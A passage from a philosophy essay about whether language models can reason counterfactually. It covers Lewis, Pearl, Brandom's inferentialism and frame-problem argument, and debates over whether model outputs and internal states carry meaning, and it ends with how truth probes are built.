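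Sometimes, though, people reason backwards. In an example Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts this "back-tracking" argument in a context that invites it, but says we soon return to treating the past as settled.

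Holding the past fixed and recalculating everything later is still not quite right. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin then comes up heads, "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds true. But this requires holding fixed how the coin landed, which happened after the supposed bet. Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of such cases. The obvious explanation is that betting doesn't affect how a coin lands, which suggests that we should hold fixed whatever the supposed change wouldn't affect.

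### Judging under a supposition

Timothy Williamson's account of how people judge counterfactuals is closer to what they do than surveying possible worlds is. Suppose a rock rolls down a hillside and a bush stops it, and you wonder where it would have gone if the bush hadn't been there. You imagine the scene without the bush, using the same sense of how rocks roll that you would use to predict the path of a real one. If you judge, within the supposition, that the rock ends up in the lake, you accept that it would have ended up there.

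Williamson's procedure doesn't require the thinker to list which beliefs to keep. Much of the background is in the thinker's skill at prediction, which may be hard to put into sentences. This makes it less clear that "commitment" is the right word for what stays fixed. But the skill still has to stay fixed, because if your sense of how rocks move changed between imagining the hillside with the bush and imagining it without, you couldn't attribute the difference in outcome to the bush.

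### Pearl's three levels and three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaces the vague idea of resemblance with an explicit model of what causes what. He distinguishes three levels of question. Tiehen explains the first two in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, using church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. In the month after the church prayed for rain, the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher than at other times.

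First-level questions are about association, such as how likely rain is given that the church has prayed. Second-level questions are about intervention, such as how likely rain would be if somebody made the church pray. The two answers can differ. The economists who studied the records think that droughts made people pray and that, in this region, droughts also tended to lead to rain. If so, prayer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. Third-level questions are about counterfactuals, such as whether it would have rained if the church hadn't prayed, given that it did pray and it rained.

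Pearl answers third-level questions in three steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the church prays if and only if there is a drought, and rain comes if and only if there has been a drought.

1. Infer the hidden facts. The church prayed and it rained, so there was a drought.
2. Change one variable. Set prayer to "no", and disconnect it from drought, so that its new value tells us nothing about the weather.
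3. Predict. There was still a drought, and rain follows a drought, so it would have rained anyway.

In step 3, the reasoner must still believe that there was a drought, as she inferred in step 1. If she forgot this and treated her new supposition as evidence, she would reason that without prayer there was no drought, and that without a drought there was no rain. She would then be answering a first-level question by mistake. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out that in models like Pearl's, the actual and imagined worlds have, by definition, the same hidden factors, and the same equations wherever nobody has intervened.

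### The bridge and the tunnel

The accounts so far mostly concern one supposition at a time, but deliberation compares at least two. Suppose Omar can drive to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. The bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, because he then has to turn back and go round. The tunnel route takes 35 minutes if the bridge is open and 45 if it is closed, because a closure adds traffic. He has to choose a route before he can find out whether the bridge is open.

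If the chance of closure is 0.2, the bridge takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes on average. The other averages work the same way.

| Chance that the bridge is closed | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 0.6 | 44 minutes | 41 minutes |

Omar should take the bridge if the chance of closure is 0.2 and the tunnel if it is 0.6. Suppose he considers the bridge with last week's closures in mind and puts the chance at 0.6, then considers the tunnel in a more optimistic mood and puts it at 0.2. He compares 44 minutes with 37 and takes the tunnel. Each figure is correct for the chance he used, but no single chance of closure gives both. If his considered view is 0.2, taking the tunnel will add nine minutes to his trip on average. If he had instead used 0.2 for the bridge and 0.6 for the tunnel, he would have compared 28 minutes with 41 and taken the bridge.

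The two figures could legitimately differ if Omar's choice affected the closure. With a load so wide that the police would probably close the bridge if he took it, he could consistently use 0.6 for the bridge and 0.2 for the tunnel. It is not enough for his choice to be a sign of the closure. He might reason, as in the example of Jim's pride, that if he took the tunnel, it would have to be because he had heard the bridge was closed. He would then judge the tunnel by days when the bridge is closed and the bridge by days when it is open, which would make the bridge look better than it is.

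Small changes in Omar's estimate of the chance of closure don't affect his choice if the expected times for the two routes are far enough apart. If he uses 0.4 for the bridge and 0.2 for the tunnel, he gets 36 minutes against 37 and still takes the bridge, as he would if he used either figure for both. He doesn't even have to keep the estimate in mind while he considers each route in turn. If p is the chance of closure, the bridge takes 20 + 40p minutes and the tunnel 35 + 10p, so the bridge is faster whenever p is below a half. He can work that out first and then check once whether his estimate is below a half. The same opinion must bear on both options, but he can hold it briefly.

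### Three strengths of stability

The weakest form of stability requires the thinker to judge all the options in one deliberation against the same background, except where an option itself changes it. A stronger form requires her to rely on the same background if the question is reworded. The strongest requires her to keep relying on it in later conversations with other people, unless she has learned something relevant.

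The example of the bridge and the tunnel shows only that background beliefs must stay fixed within a single deliberation. Suppose Omar puts the chance of the same outcome at 0.2 when the radio presenter asks whether the bridge will be open, and at 0.6 when she asks whether it will be closed. As long as he uses one figure throughout each deliberation, he compares his routes properly both times. The wording affects the comparison only if it changes partway through, for example if he thinks of the bridge as "open" while considering one route and "closed" while considering the other.

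Something is still wrong with Omar, but we need another premise to say what. One candidate is that a belief is an attitude to a proposition, and that "the bridge will be open" and "the bridge won't be closed" express the same proposition. If his estimate depends on which words he hears, it is doubtful that he has any settled belief about the bridge. Another is that a good decision depends on the evidence, and the presenter's choice of words isn't evidence about the bridge. Neither premise follows from the fact that Omar compares his options.

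Stability across conversations is harder to defend, but one defense appeals to plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that plans are useful because they let us coordinate with our future selves and with each other, which they can't do if we constantly reconsider them. If Omar thinks on Sunday that the bridge will probably be closed all week, he might buy a weekly pass for the tunnel. If on Monday, having heard nothing new, he thinks the bridge will probably be open and drives over it, he has wasted his money.

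Some evidence suggests that counterfactual thinking helps people in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments, presented by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, on how people respond to things that have happened to them. Those who used certain counterfactual thoughts to form plans did better in related situations later. Those who dwelt on how things could have been worse, or didn't think counterfactually at all, did not improve. To benefit, a person has to carry something forward from one occasion to the next, but it may be only the plan. Omar could write "tunnel" in his diary, forget why, and still benefit from Sunday's thinking.

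Accountability could also support the strongest form. If Omar tells a colleague that the bridge will probably be closed, and she takes the tunnel as a result, she can fairly ask him about it the next day. He should stand by what he said or explain what changed. This is commitment in the social sense, and whether reasoning itself depends on it is a separate, normative question. Comparing routes doesn't require it, since Omar could compare them without ever speaking to anyone.

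Step 2 of the argument is therefore ambiguous. If "stable across contexts" means stable across the suppositions in one deliberation, the claim is well supported, at least to the extent that the decision depends on the background beliefs. An instance of a language model that lasted for a single conversation could meet that requirement. If the phrase means stable across rewordings or across conversations, the argument needs a further premise about belief, good decisions, plans or accountability. A thinker who failed to meet either of these stronger requirements might be unreliable, or useless as a colleague, and still deliberate.

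### Caesar's catapults

The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what Julius Caesar would have done if he had been in charge in the Korean War. If we are discussing how ruthless he was, we keep his character, give him modern weapons, and might answer that he would have used the atom bomb. If we are discussing what he knew about warfare, we keep the weapons he knew and might answer that he would have used catapults. Someone could give both answers in different discussions without changing her mind about Caesar or Korea.

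Other questions require different background beliefs. *Counterfactuals* (Edgington, 2008) describes a doctor who rules out a liver problem because the blood test was normal, and it wouldn't have been if the liver had been at fault. To reason this way, she has to keep her general medical knowledge but set aside the test result while she supposes the liver problem. If she kept the result, she could never find that the supposition conflicts with it.

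Park and colleagues discuss a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. If we ask whether she would have passed had somebody forced her to attend, we keep her habits as they were. If we ask whether she would have passed had we observed her attending, we may infer that she would have been more diligent in other ways too. Park and colleagues argue that a general theory should let the actual and counterfactual worlds share anything from no information to as much as possible, instead of fixing the amount in advance.

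This is a strong objection to requiring people to keep the same things fixed in every conversation, but not to the weakest form of stability. Lewis says that it is right to give either answer about Caesar, "though not to say both together". A historian would make Omar's mistake by arguing that Caesar would have won quickly, because he had atom bombs, and cheaply, because catapults cost so little.

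Changing a background belief for a reason is also different from drift. The reason might be new evidence, a supposition that bears on the belief, or a change in what the questioner wants to know. Omar has none of these reasons when his estimate moves from 0.2 to 0.6 as he turns from one route to the other.

The difference can be hard for an observer to see, because the wording is often the only sign of the purpose. Lewis remarks that phrases like "there would have to have been" encourage a listener to reason backwards from the supposition. So if someone's answer changes when we reword a question, we have to check that we haven't asked a different one. "Will the bridge be shut?" and "Will the bridge be closed?" should get the same answer. But the answers to "Which way is quicker on average?" and "Which way is safer if you have a plane to catch?" can differ even if the chance of closure stays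 the same, because the tunnel's worst case is 45 minutes and the bridge's is 60.

### Fragmented belief

A different objection is that people don't meet the stronger standards either. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions.

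Andy Egan argues that having a mind divided into separate compartments can be an advantage. If we tend to believe what we seem to see before we have checked it, the divisions can stop a mistake from spreading at once to all our other beliefs. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a person's information as available for some tasks and not for others. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but they agree immediately that "dreamt" is one.

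If deliberation required the same beliefs to be available in every conversation and under every wording, hardly anybody would deliberate. Fragmented beliefs may explain Omar's reasoning, but they don't excuse it. Thinking about the bridge may bring up what he heard on the news, while thinking about the tunnel may bring up what he remembers of his usual drive. People with fragmented beliefs can deliberate well only when they rely on the same fragment throughout the comparison, or when they notice the conflict and settle it.

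Fragmentation is also more orderly than drift. Someone who can't think of "dreamt" when asked for a word ending in "mt" will usually recognise it when somebody suggests it. We can say what information she has available for each task, and when she considers two conflicting fragments together, she has a reason to revise one of them, as Lewis revised his map of Princeton. If Omar's estimate changed each time he asked himself the same question for the same purpose, we couldn't credit him with one belief for the news and another for the drive, because he wouldn't reliably hold either figure on any occasion.

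## Does counterfactual reasoning require commitments one can be held to?

The account of meaning developed by the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom suggests that counterfactual reasoning requires being answerable to other people, even though Omar can compare the bridge with the tunnel without telling anyone. In Brandom's version, Omar can have thoughts about bridges only because he takes part in a practice in which people make claims, ask each other for reasons, and withdraw what they can't defend. If Brandom is right, step 2 of the argument against language models concerns social as well as psychological commitment, and a system that could never take on a social commitment could not reason counterfactually, however steady its internal states were.

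### Knowing what a claim commits one to

A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom (2008) argues in *Modality and Normativity* that the parrot hasn't claimed that anything is red, because it doesn't know what else the claim would commit it to. A person who makes the claim is committed to the thing being coloured and not being green.

Sellars wanted to explain concepts by their role in reasoning rather than by their origin in experience. Brandom developed this idea into what he calls inferentialism. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he explains that to understand what someone has said is to know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it.

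When Fred says that the dishwasher is broken, he commits himself to the claim that it won't wash tonight's plates. His claim is incompatible with the machine working normally. If he heard a motor grind to a halt, he may be entitled to his claim. But suppose Wilma knows that the noise came from the fridge. She will treat Fred as committed to the claim but not entitled to it. Once she tells him about the fridge, he has to find another reason or withdraw the claim.

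Brandom describes this as keeping score. He imagines a game in which players put down counters that stand for sentences. A player's score consists of the sentences he is prepared to assert, and every new counter changes it. Someone who puts down "The swatch is red" ought to add "The swatch is coloured", whether or not he thinks of it. Players must also distinguish the claims a person is entitled to from those he isn't, since asking for reasons would be pointless if nobody could lack them. In ordinary life people keep score without counters. If Fred says the dishwasher is broken and then starts loading it, Wilma notices that his behaviour doesn't fit what he said.

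Brandom defends the "ought" by arguing that an assertion has to make a difference to what else it is appropriate to say, believe or do. He can imagine someone with one idle belief, such as that cows look goofy, from which nothing follows. But if all of a person's "beliefs" were like that, we would have no reason to call them beliefs.

This shows that beliefs have to be connected, but habit doesn't seem enough to connect them. People who say that something is red usually agree, if asked, that it is coloured, but people don't always draw the conclusions they should. If Fred absent-mindedly loads the broken dishwasher, he has made a mistake. He hasn't started using "broken" in a new sense, though a record of his habits alone might fit either description.

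Even if we accept the "ought", it doesn't follow that a thinker must be answerable to other people. Brandom says that speakers treat each other and themselves as having commitments and entitlements. A castaway who grew up among other people can go on doing this alone. But Brandom has to deny that a creature that has never exchanged reasons with anyone has propositional thoughts, whereas a representationalist can credit it with beliefs if its internal representations guide inference in the right way. The game with counters doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only what is needed to make an assertion. Somebody who thinks that belief comes first, and that assertion merely expresses it, can accept everything Brandom says about the game and still think that the solitary creature has beliefs.

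### Brandom's match

Goodman uses an unstruck match to ask which facts we may keep when we suppose something false. Brandom uses a match to show what people must already be able to do to understand ordinary sentences. In his example, each added premise reverses the conclusion.

| What we are told | Will the match light? |
|---|---|
| I strike a dry, well-made match | Yes |
| There is also a strong magnetic field | No |
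| The match is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic fields | Yes |
| There is also too little oxygen | No |

The physics is doubtful, but the pattern is common. A doctor who infers an illness from a symptom could list many exceptions to that inference. A valid mathematical proof, however, stays valid when premises are added. Logicians call reasoning that lacks this property "non-monotonic".

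Brandom thinks that a speaker who adds "other things being equal" to protect the inference is warning that it has exceptions he or she hasn't listed. He points out that if the phrase excluded everything that could stop the match from lighting, we would be saying only that the match will light unless it doesn't.

Someone who understands "the lioness is hungry" will infer that any prey within the lioness's reach is in danger, and will have some sense of when this inference would fail. It would still hold if the lioness were two inches further east or if today were Tuesday, but not if somebody had shot her with a tranquilliser dart or a plane had crashed on top of her. Brandom calls the changes under which an inference would still hold its "range of counterfactual robustness". A speaker can be wrong about particular cases, but Brandom thinks that a speaker who made no such distinctions at all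 would not understand the claim.

Even accidental truths have such a range. Suppose all the coins in Brandom's pocket happen to be copper. If he put a silver coin in his pocket, it wouldn't turn into copper. But if he randomly picked one of the coins already there, it would be copper.

Brandom supports his view with an argument about changing one's mind. A new belief might upset any of the inferences a person relies on, as learning about the oxygen upsets the inference about the match. Giving up a belief can do the same. If she finds out that there is no Faraday cage, she has to worry about the magnetic field again. Many of her beliefs rest on such inferences, and she has to be able to defend a good number of her beliefs when challenged. But nobody can recheck all her beliefs whenever one changes, so she has to pick out the inferences that the change might upset and leave the others alone.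 To do that, she must already distinguish, for each inference, the changes that matter from the ones that don't.

Brandom (2014) compares this process to breathing. A thinker takes in new commitments and their consequences, then rejects or adjusts old ones that conflict with them. In belief revision theory, the order of entrenchment determines which of the conflicting beliefs she gives up. Brandom's problem arises earlier, because the thinker first has to find the beliefs that may have to change.

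The updating argument includes the premise that speakers must be able to defend their beliefs, which brings in commitment in the social sense, but it hardly needs that premise. Suppose the council fixes the drains under Ana's underpass. Even if nobody ever asks her to justify her route, she needs to update her beliefs about the bus, or she will keep avoiding it after it becomes the quicker option. Wanting to get to work is as good a reason to update as wanting to answer critics. So the argument supports requiring standing beliefs that respond to one another, but gives little extra support to the claim that a thinker must be answerable to anyone.

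### From "is" to "would"

David Hume thought that we learn from experience what happens but not what has to happen, which made talk of laws and necessity look suspect. Immanuel Kant replied that we couldn't describe what happens without some grasp of what could and couldn't happen. Brandom says, for instance, that nobody has the concept of a cat unless they know that a cat on a mat could still be there if the light were slightly different, but not if an asteroid had wiped out all life on Earth. Sellars stated the idea in the title of his 1948 paper, *Concepts as Involving Laws, and Inconceivable Without Them*.

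Brandom develops this into what he calls the modal Kant-Sellars thesis. Modal vocabulary includes words such as "must", "possible" and "would". The thesis has two parts:

1. Anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already knows how to do everything needed to start using modal words.
2. Modal words make explicit the connections and commitments that are already implicit in the use of ordinary words.

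A community whose language has no word for "would" could still treat a lioness's hunger as a reason to think that nearby prey is in danger. Its members could treat it as a good reason on Tuesdays too, but not when she has a tranquilizer dart in her side. To introduce counterfactuals, they would need only a new kind of sentence, which they could assert when they would still accept the inference under a given change. "If it were Tuesday, the prey would still be in danger" would let them say what they could previously only show by how they reasoned.

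Brandom takes part of his account of counterfactuals from Gilbert Ryle. Ryle noticed that if somebody says anyone who walks under a ladder will have bad luck that day, the natural way to disagree is to say that a person might do it and be fine. So Brandom takes "if p were true, q would be true" to mean that p can't be true while q is false. He explains this kind of impossibility in terms of which claims are incompatible with each other. "Coda is a dog" entails "Coda is a mammal" because every claim incompatible with Coda's being a mammal is also incompatible with Coda's being a dog.

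One worry is that "copper must melt at 1084 °C" is about copper, not inferences, and would be true even if nobody had ever inferred anything. Brandom agrees. He holds that a person who says this endorses an inference without saying anything about inferences. He borrows a comparison from Sellars, who pointed out that someone who says "The sky is clear" reveals something about his beliefs while talking only about the weather.

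The thesis doesn't imply that all speakers are good at counterfactuals. Many six-year-olds, who have been talking for years, said that the floor in the muddy-shoes story would be clean. Brandom can reply that they have the necessary abilities but haven't yet learned to combine them. This makes the thesis hard to test, because failing at counterfactuals doesn't count against it. The thesis also implies that whether a language model understands its counterfactual sentences depends partly on whether it understands the ordinary words in them. A model that understood "cat" and "hungry" in Brandom's sense would already have what it needs to learn "would", but without that understanding, using "would" fluently wouldn't help.

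### Samuels and Scharp's objection

Brandom thinks conditionals and modal words have a privileged status because they make explicit something every language user can already do. He calls vocabulary with this status "universal LX". Samuels and Scharp (2017), in *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, argue that neither "if" nor modal vocabulary qualifies.

Modal words have the privileged status only if there is a practice that all speakers engage in, that is enough in principle for learning modal words, and that modal words specify. Brandom's candidate is the practice of making inferences with some sense of which changes they would survive. But nobody can use "would" properly without being able to make assertions, so this practice alone isn't enough for learning modal words. If we add asserting to the practice, modal words no longer specify all of it, because "would" neither describes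 asserting nor makes it explicit. We can use a conditional in a question or a supposition without asserting it.

This is a good objection to the second part of Brandom's thesis as he formulates it, but it hardly weakens the first. Brandom thinks asserting and inferring always come together, so he can say that the two are jointly enough for learning modal words. Samuels and Scharp grant this for the sake of argument. They also accept that modal notions are in some way implicit in ordinary description.

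Brandom has a parallel thesis about normative words such as "committed" and "entitled", which he thinks make explicit the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Samuels and Scharp suspect that their objection doesn't affect this thesis, since giving a reason already involves asserting something. The objection therefore does little to undermine the view that reasoners must be answerable to each other. The problem for that view is still the solitary creature that seems to have beliefs.

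### Brandom's argument about artificial intelligence

Brandom also uses updating to raise a doubt about whether an algorithm could build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities. The argument appears in chapter 3 of his book *Between Saying and Doing*, which began as a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (Brandom, 2007). He accepts the Turing test, on which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell it from a human speaker by talking to it. If a machine could pass however long and wide-ranging the conversation, he sees no point in denying that it really talks.

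An algorithm can build the ability to do long division in this way. A pupil can learn to multiply and subtract before she can divide, and then divide by following a procedure that tells her when to do each. But Brandom thinks that wiggling a finger probably can't be broken down like this, because people don't do it by doing something else.

If talking is like long division, an algorithm must be able to combine simpler abilities into talking, and something must be able to have each of those abilities without being able to talk. Without this second condition, the claim would be trivial, because we could count talking itself as one of the abilities.

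To show that talking isn't like this, Brandom needs something that every speaker must be able to do and that an algorithm can't build from such ingredients. He says that updating is the best candidate he can think of, but that he has no conclusive argument.

1. Anyone who can talk must be able to update, because understanding a claim involves knowing what difference accepting it would make to one's other commitments.
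2. That difference depends on what else one believes, so any change of belief may bear on any other belief.
3. Language allows people to describe endlessly many relations between things, so news about one thing brings news of a sort about everything else.
4. Speakers must therefore ignore nearly all of these relations, and must be able to tell which ones to ignore for each inference.
5. Nobody can ignore what they can't attend to, and creatures without language can't attend to most of these relations.
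6. So there is no reason to expect that an algorithm could build this ability out of abilities that such creatures have.

Brandom illustrates the third step with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge starts up, the particles in the floor under your feet become fridgeons. Similarly, a death in Provo, Utah, might mean that you now have the same eye colour as the city's oldest inhabitant. You would never get across the room if you had to check whether facts like these affected your belief that the floor will hold you.

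We can't solve the problem by listing silly properties that people should always ignore, because any of them could matter in some situation. If you had bet that your eyes match those of Provo's oldest inhabitant, that person's death could cost you money. Brandom connects this with what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a system to update its information after a change without checking all of it.

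The weakest point is the move from step 5 to step 6. Even if only speakers can ignore fridgeons, the ability to ignore them might have simpler parts. Only people who can divide can do long division, for example, yet it consists of multiplication and subtraction. Brandom, aware that this step is delicate, claims in a footnote that the ability to ignore irrelevant relations can't be a basic ingredient, and that we have "no idea at all" how to build it from other abilities. The first claim follows from step 5, because the ingredients have to be available to things that can't talk, but the second only describes what people knew how to do in 2007.

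### Schaefer's reply

Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism and the Frame Problem*, complains that Brandom says little about why ignoring has to be a basic ability. Schaefer's main reply is that animals without language face a very similar problem and solve it.

A young animal nearby is usually a good reason for a lioness to pounce, but not if a large and protective parent is there too. So her hunting strategies have exceptions, just as the inference about the match does. A pet dog can learn that it isn't allowed on the bed, that nobody will punish it when its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means its owner is back. Schaefer argues that animals can combine what they do and notice in indefinitely many ways, and that any of these combinations could matter to what they should do next.

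Animals also ignore most of it. A lioness stalking a zebra doesn't consider whether the pebble beside her paw is smaller than the zebra, or whether to spin round three times. If a circus captured her and made her spin for her food, she would attend to spinning. Schaefer thinks people ignore fridgeons in much the same way until they take a philosophy class.

Brandom could reply that the dog combines only things it can sense or do. A dog can hear a car door, but a death in Provo may make no difference to anything it can detect. Language seems to extend the range of things a thinker can attend to, so the analogy isn't perfect.

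Schaefer's other argument is stronger. He thinks Brandom makes using language sound too intellectual. When someone walks across a floor, her surroundings, conditioning and interests bring a few considerations to mind. She never considers the rest, including fridgeons, so she doesn't need a principle for setting them aside, any more than the lioness does. Philosophers look for one because they want people to be able to justify how their belief-forming abilities work, as well as the beliefs themselves.

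If Schaefer is right, step 4 doesn't require a special ability to ignore things. We need to explain instead how the right few considerations come to mind. Schaefer admits that he hasn't solved that problem, but it no longer looks like one that only speakers have.

He also points out that Brandom's argument doesn't depend on inferentialism. Quine, for example, wasn't an inferentialist but still thought that beliefs are interconnected in the relevant way. The argument could therefore succeed even if beliefs were purely psychological states and nobody had to answer for them.

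### Systems trained on language

Brandom realises that his argument may seem to prove too much. Babies can't talk, and at some point neither could our ancestors. If an algorithm can't build talking out of the abilities of creatures without language, we need to know how any of them learned to talk. Brandom answers that they learned through training, in which a learner responds to something, a trainer reacts, and the learner becomes disposed to respond differently next time. People who can draw realistic horses might learn to draw realistic people, even if no procedure for combining simpler skills would get them there. He says the only way to find out whether a course of training works for a particular kind of learner is to try it.

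Developers trained language models on text that people had written, and then on people's rankings of responses, rather than listing simple abilities and writing a procedure for combining them into speech. This training resembles Brandom's picture of a trainer reacting to a learner, so it may seem that his argument doesn't apply to these systems.

But a trained model is still a program. It computes the probabilities for each token by doing a huge number of simple arithmetical operations, and a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being able to talk. If the model really talks, an algorithm has combined abilities that don't require language into the ability to talk. So either Brandom's pessimism was mistaken or the model doesn't really talk, however its developers produced it. The argument doesn't apply to children because we needn't assume that what they learn through training is an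 algorithm, as we must with a computer.

Brandom's two conditions require only that an algorithm combine the ingredients and that something unable to talk could have each of them. A defender of Brandom might object that arithmetic operations are the wrong ingredients to consider, because a model doesn't talk by doing sums in the way that a pupil divides by multiplying and subtracting. That difference is real, but the two conditions don't exclude cases like the model's.

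His argument therefore bears on language models, but it gives little reason to think that they can't update as speakers do. It relied on the premise that nobody had any idea how to build that ability, and training can produce programs that nobody would have known how to write. Whether training has given language models this ability is an empirical question, as Brandom says about training in general.

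Brandom gave the lecture fifteen years before the release of ChatGPT. In 2018, he told AI researchers and psychologists to distinguish concepts that merely label things from concepts that describe them. He also suggested that inferentialism could help us understand the "challenges and prospects of artificial sapience", treating the matter as open. These remarks also predate ChatGPT, so he wasn't judging today's chatbots. Others have since applied inferentialism to language models, including Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, and Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*.

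Brandom's account of updating suggests testing whether a model that receives a new fact changes the conclusions that depend on it and leaves the others as they were. Familiar examples may be poor tests, because people mostly write about what they consider relevant. An author who describes someone striking a match might mention that the match is damp, but won't mention whose fridge is on. A model trained on such text can benefit from its authors having already left out what they considered irrelevant. To find out whether the model can judge relevance for itself, we would have to give it combinations of facts that nobody is likely to have written about.

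## Do language models have propositional content?

Whether a language model's sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether its internal states have propositional content. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* contains thousands of meaningful sentences, but the photocopier has no thoughts about pesticides. Conversely, someone who knows no French might read a French sentence aloud from a phonetic script while worrying about her rent. She is thinking, but it is doubtful whether she has said anything in French.

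Step 3 of the argument against language models mainly concerns internal states, because Ana can suppose that she takes the bus without saying so. But the sentences models write also matter, because many of them write out reasoning before they answer, and if they suppose anything, they may do some of it there.

### The case against meaningful outputs

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence has meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them. In their main example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge her statement false. If that judgment is right, "bat" referred to the animal because that is what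 Sita had in mind.

An opponent could accept this for ambiguous words but deny it for all other words. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions, and they think her intentions do this. It is enough that a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat", even if she doesn't think about conventions and couldn't state them.

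They include counterfactuals among the expressions whose meaning depends on context. When a historian says that Caesar would have used catapults in Korea, we keep his knowledge of weapons fixed because of her purpose in saying it. If a model produces the same sentence with no purpose, nothing settles, on their view, which possibilities the sentence describes.

They give several reasons to think that models lack the right intentions. A model receives "bat" as the same numbered token whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same type of network can learn to process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model can register that its tokens are words. Chance also affects which token comes next, and a model's candidate tokens can lead to sentences that contradict each other, whereas Sita might choose between several ways of expressing one thought.

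The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because each token starts out as a fixed vector, or list of numbers, which the network then changes according to the surrounding words. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution, and that processing words in context avoids this. The vector for "bat" will likewise be different after a question about flying mammals than after one about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that the difference reflects only which words tend to occur together, but then the dispute is about what the internal states represent, which the token's number can't settle.

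### Borrowed meaning

Some philosophers reply that a model can borrow meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine a student called Lucy who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's use of "Peano" could refer to him for the same reason.

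Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention would be very slight, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Hattangadi and Schoubye insist that ambiguous words require more specific intentions.

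Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain what a system's words refer to without appealing to intentions. On their account, a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information that the system has learned in training to associate with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, in which case a model telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a problem for the account as it stands, but it is easily repaired by counting the context window as a source too. The customer's own details are in the context window, and they are a more obvious source of the sentence about his credit than anything in the training text.

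A different reply is that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this idea to language models, and it works best for logical words. On this view, to mean "and" by a word is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B together, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are already propositions.

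That is a good objection to explaining "and" on its own. It is less convincing against a whole vocabulary in which "rain", "flood" and "umbrella" are each connected to thousands of other words, because the circuit has no comparable connections. Still, even a rich pattern might fit more than one subject. Brandom would also want more than a pattern of dispositions, since his scorekeeping requires commitments.

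Grindrod thinks that much of this debate wrongly relies on theories of mental content, which explain how a state of mind comes to be about something. He instead applies to language models two theories of linguistic content, which explain what an ordinary speaker has to do to use an existing language meaningfully.

Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named, from consumers, who pick up the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use, so they depend on people but still use names meaningfully. Ruth Millikan holds that words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers, and that a new use of a word has meaning if this function helps explain why the word was produced again. The function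 doesn't help explain an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a word. Grindrod argues that it does help explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use the word.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a naming practice, and Grindrod has to drop this requirement. Grindrod also admits that words like "that" remain a problem, because what they refer to often depends on gestures or surroundings a model has little access to.

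Even so, Grindrod's is the most persuasive of the replies. Hattangadi and Schoubye think users read meaning into a model's outputs, as someone might read meaning into the ant's trail. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if an ant's trail gave correct directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, and it is no coincidence when a chatbot does. If Grindrod is right, a model's written counterfactuals can be true or false, and other sentences can negate them or follow from them. But a photocopied counterfactual has these properties too, so to find out whether a model supposes anything, we have to look at its internal states. Grindrod accepts that a model with only pre-training probably has no mental content.

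### Information and use

For a state inside a system to represent something, it should carry information about that thing, and the system should use the information. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Researchers use probes to test whether a state carries information and interventions to test whether the system uses it.

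Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how to build a probe that looks for truth.

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Feed each statement to the language model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes, at the last word, the only point where they can reflect the whole statement.
3. Train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the label from those numbers alone.
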